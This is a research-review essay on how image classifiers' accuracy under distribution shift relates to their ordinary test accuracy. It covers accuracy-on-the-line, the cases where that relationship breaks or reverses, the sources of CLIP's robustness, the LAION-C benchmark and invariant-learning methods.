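The distance β does not appear in the formula because a random direction in d dimensions is nearly at right angles to the classifier's weights, so the effect of a shift in that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Suppose α = γ, β is three times the new spread and d = 10,000. A random shift then typically changes an accuracy of 95% by about 0.3 points. An attacker would instead choose the direction exactly opposed to the weights, which lowers the accuracy to about 9% even though the centres move the same distance. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of adversarial examples uses the same arithmetic.

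This model supports the claim that an adversarial change is a worst case of distribution shift, and suggests why adversarial changes behave so differently from other shifts in practice. A shift chosen to defeat one classifier harms others only to the extent that their weights point in similar directions. Two classifiers with the same ordinary accuracy can then have very different accuracies under the shift, so the linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy disappears. We can therefore learn little about attacks from studying shifts that were not designed to defeat a network.

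### Where the line breaks or reverses

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with simple Gaussian noise fits the line poorly, with an R² of only 0.44. A possible explanation, based on the mathematical model, is that photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, while this noise is equally strong in every direction, so adding it changes the shape of the distribution as well as its size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise with the same shape as the CIFAR-10 data, and R² rose to 0.93. The explanation does not account for why the corruptions in ImageNet-C give closer linear fits than the same corruptions of CIFAR-10.

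Results on Camelyon17 follow no clear line. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, but applying stronger random changes to the training images reduced it. Miller and colleagues suspected that many samples from one hospital are nearly alike, so the test contains less independent information than its size suggests. They imitated this in CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few images, and the variation increased there too.

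This exception is a problem for medical users, since Zech and colleagues had also found that moving between hospitals can change a model's performance in ways its original test does not reveal. Users can partly check for it without labels from the new hospital by measuring agreement, which is how often two models give the same answer. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, agreement between networks follows a line with the same slope and position, and that when accuracy does not, as on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, agreement doesn't either. One can therefore plot agreement on the new data, estimate accuracy if the points form a line, and distrust the estimate if they scatter.

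Models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data sometimes have lower accuracy on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) collects examples of this from earlier work, including several that the original researchers had not remarked on. For instance, Kaplun and colleagues found a subset of CIFAR images, called CIFAR-10-Neg, on which more accurate classifiers do worse. This shows that the reversal can happen with photographs, but not that it is common.

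The same paper proposes that the relationship between accuracy on the two tests depends on how severe the shift is. When the shift is mild, most predictive cues keep working, so a model that learns more of them does better on both tests. A severe shift reverses some cues, and the models that used them best on ordinary data lose the most accuracy. On this account, the conflict between clean and robust accuracy in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem is an extreme case of such a reversal.

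Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training labels can also reverse the line when combined with nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the class. They prove a lower bound on a linear classifier's error on shifted data under these conditions. One plausible mechanism is that a model uses the nuisance features to fit the wrong labels, which does little harm until a shift changes those features. Fitting wrong labels also made Nakkiran's network fragile on black and white images.

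### Why CLIP left the line

CLIP can classify pictures without training on ImageNet. Its text half turns a description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat", into weights for that class, and the model chooses the class whose weights best match the picture. Using a model on a task it wasn't specifically trained for in this way is called zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and reported that it was much more robust to ImageNet's natural shifts than earlier networks.

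CLIP differed from those networks in its training images, its use of captions as labels, and its contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption. Any of these differences might have made it robust. Fang and colleagues tested them separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). Their experiments ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the loss as the main cause. Replacing ImageNet photographs with images from YFCC, a large web collection, changed robustness substantially. They concluded that robustness depends mainly on the choice of training images, and that captions help mostly by making large, varied training sets easy to assemble.

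This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that a larger sample of ImageNet itself brings no effective robustness, since the kind of image matters more than the number. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) discusses Fang and colleagues' result but still describes the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. It notes that experiments with less accurate models had shown how important it is to hold the training data constant when comparing methods.

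"Robust" is also hard to define for a model like CLIP. A network trained on ImageNet has an advantage on the ImageNet test because it has learned patterns specific to that dataset. Zero-shot CLIP's ImageNet score lacks this advantage, which could partly explain why CLIP lies above the line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on new test sets.

In a similar experiment, Miller and colleagues had networks trained only on ImageNet sort images into CIFAR-10's ten classes. The gap between their scores on the original CIFAR-10 test and its repeat, CIFAR-10.2, was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on the repeat. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from the repeat being harder for current methods, and part from fitting the original collection. Two CLIP models lay only slightly above the ordinary line on this test. Further training on the target task usually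 brought models closer to the line.

### Whether the web already contains the test

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training images, their variety might have taught it cues that work under any shift, or they might simply include the kinds of picture that the shifted tests use. Blur and fog are absent or rare in ImageNet's training set but common on the web. *LAION-C* shows photographs from LAION-400M, a web collection of images and text, with damage much like that in ImageNet-C. It also cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that test sets based on artistic style overlap with LAION-400M. For models trained on such data, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R are no longer clearly outside the training distribution.

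The benchmark introduced in *LAION-C* uses six artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- a mosaic that replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour
- a drawing of the picture in short, bent vertical lines
- "glitches" that move parts of the picture sideways and separate its colours
- a checkerboard of brighter and darker squares
- overlapping geometric shapes
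- small stickers cut from other photographs

Nineteen people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. The table shows average accuracy over five intensities. The best model can differ between the rows for separate distortions.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
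| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

The best model overall, a large vision transformer from the EVA family, had an ImageNet accuracy of 89.8%. A ResNet-50 with 81.2% on ImageNet scored 19.9% on the new distortions. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, about as well as the best person. The newer models also do much better on distortions they probably weren't trained on, so exposure to blur and fog can't fully explain the progress since ResNet-50.

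That progress need not come from recognising objects as people do. The stickers cover 66% to 92% of the object, depending on intensity, and the researchers suspect that models use whatever background remains visible. The results could therefore reflect both real robustness and a shortcut that still works despite the distortion.

It is hard to establish how unfamiliar the distortions are to models. The researchers point out that models do worse on them than on ImageNet-C, but distortions can also lower accuracy by removing information needed to recognize a picture. To check for this, they trained one model on the distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, so most of the needed information was still there. They also compared the collections using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in a network's features. The distance from LAION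 was about 70 for the new pictures and about 40 for ImageNet-C. These checks are sensible, but none shows that a model never saw a similar picture.

In Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison, most CLIP models resisted altered images less well than the size of their training sets would predict, which the researchers attributed to poorly selected web images. For a given CLIP design, though, more training data nearly always helped. On average, attacks succeeded about equally often against models trained with contrastive learning (27.9%) and self-supervised learning (28.4%), which is consistent with Fang and colleagues' claim that the loss matters less than the data. The average was 34.3% for supervised learning, but the groups also differed in their data and model sizes.

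### Learning the cues that hold everywhere

Collecting varied data is one response to distribution shift. Another is to train on data from several known environments, such as different hospitals or camera sites, and learn only the cues that work the same way in all of them. Suppose 95% of cows stand on grass at one farm and 60% at another. A classifier for the first farm should give grass a large weight and a classifier for the second should give it a small one, but both should give the shape of a cow the same weight. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features for which a single final classifier is best in every environment, so in this example it should keep shape and drop grass.

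In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested whether such methods work in practice. They built DomainBed, a set of datasets with several environments each, and tuned the methods comparably. Taori and colleagues report that ordinary training matched or outperformed the eight special methods in the comparison, and they saw this as similar to their own finding that few robustness methods move a network off the line.

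One possible reply is that researchers normally choose a method's settings by its accuracy on the environments they have, which can discard the versions that would do best in a new one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* describes cases where this happens because accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data move in opposite directions. Giving every method the same tuning would not remove the problem. But someone who has no labelled data from the new environment cannot tune on it, so a method that works only with better tuning is of limited use to them.

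Another reply is that a method for ignoring misleading cues can help only if the training environments show that the cues are misleading. If 95% of cows stand on grass at both farms, grass looks as dependable as shape, and nothing in the data would lead IRM to drop it. Several remedies clearly beat ordinary training on Waterbirds, a more favourable case because the cue is strong and researchers know which images contradict it. These results are compatible with DomainBed's because researchers know more about the shift in Waterbirds.

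More recent evidence does not favour IRM when the groups are unknown. Gourabathina and colleagues tested it on tabular records of heart patients, rather than images, without giving any method the patients' group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 89.9% with IRM and 93.3% with ordinary training, and IRM's average accuracy was also lower. This is only one dataset, but it shows that trying to remove unstable cues can lower both worst-group and average accuracy.

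### From correlation to cause

The fact that many models fall on a line suggests, but doesn't prove, that raising ordinary accuracy raises shifted accuracy. The strongest support comes from experiments in which Miller and colleagues changed the training. They trained on fewer images, stopped earlier or altered the settings, and the models moved along the line each time. Because these were interventions, they show that these particular changes affect both accuracies together. They don't show that every future method will do the same, and networks trained on other data already fall off the line.

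Comparisons of finished models are weaker evidence about what makes a network robust. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to brightness changes had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the highest of any synthetic change they examined. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened pictures was 0.3 points below the ImageNetV2 line. Similarly, training on changes of colour saturation reduced the accuracy drop under such changes from 12 points to 1, but the drop on video frames only from 19 to 18. Something else, probably the choice of training data or method, made some networks better on both kinds of test.

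The models in such comparisons also differ in several ways at once. In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, for example, model size and training-set size had a correlation of 0.59. Many networks share a design or training set, so 200 networks provide far fewer than 200 independent pieces of evidence.

*STAMP* (2026) proposes a score that estimates how accurate a network will be under a distribution shift without using any data from the shifted distribution. The score is 1 − u/v, where u is the average squared difference between the network's outputs on "stable" pairs of inputs and v is the same average on random pairs. A network scores close to 1 if its outputs differ little within stable pairs but a lot between unrelated inputs. After controlling for ordinary accuracy, the score's correlation with accuracy under shift was 0.94 on ObjectNet, 0.76 on ImageNet-A, 0.70 on ImageNet-R and 0.66 on ImageNet-C.

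Those correlations are consistent with the straight lines, because they concern only the part of shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy does not explain, which may be small. The paper describes its explanation, that larger shifts expose more of what the score measures, as a heuristic and not a proof. The correlations also do not establish that training a network to raise its score would make it more robust, and the brightness experiment is a reason not to assume that it would.
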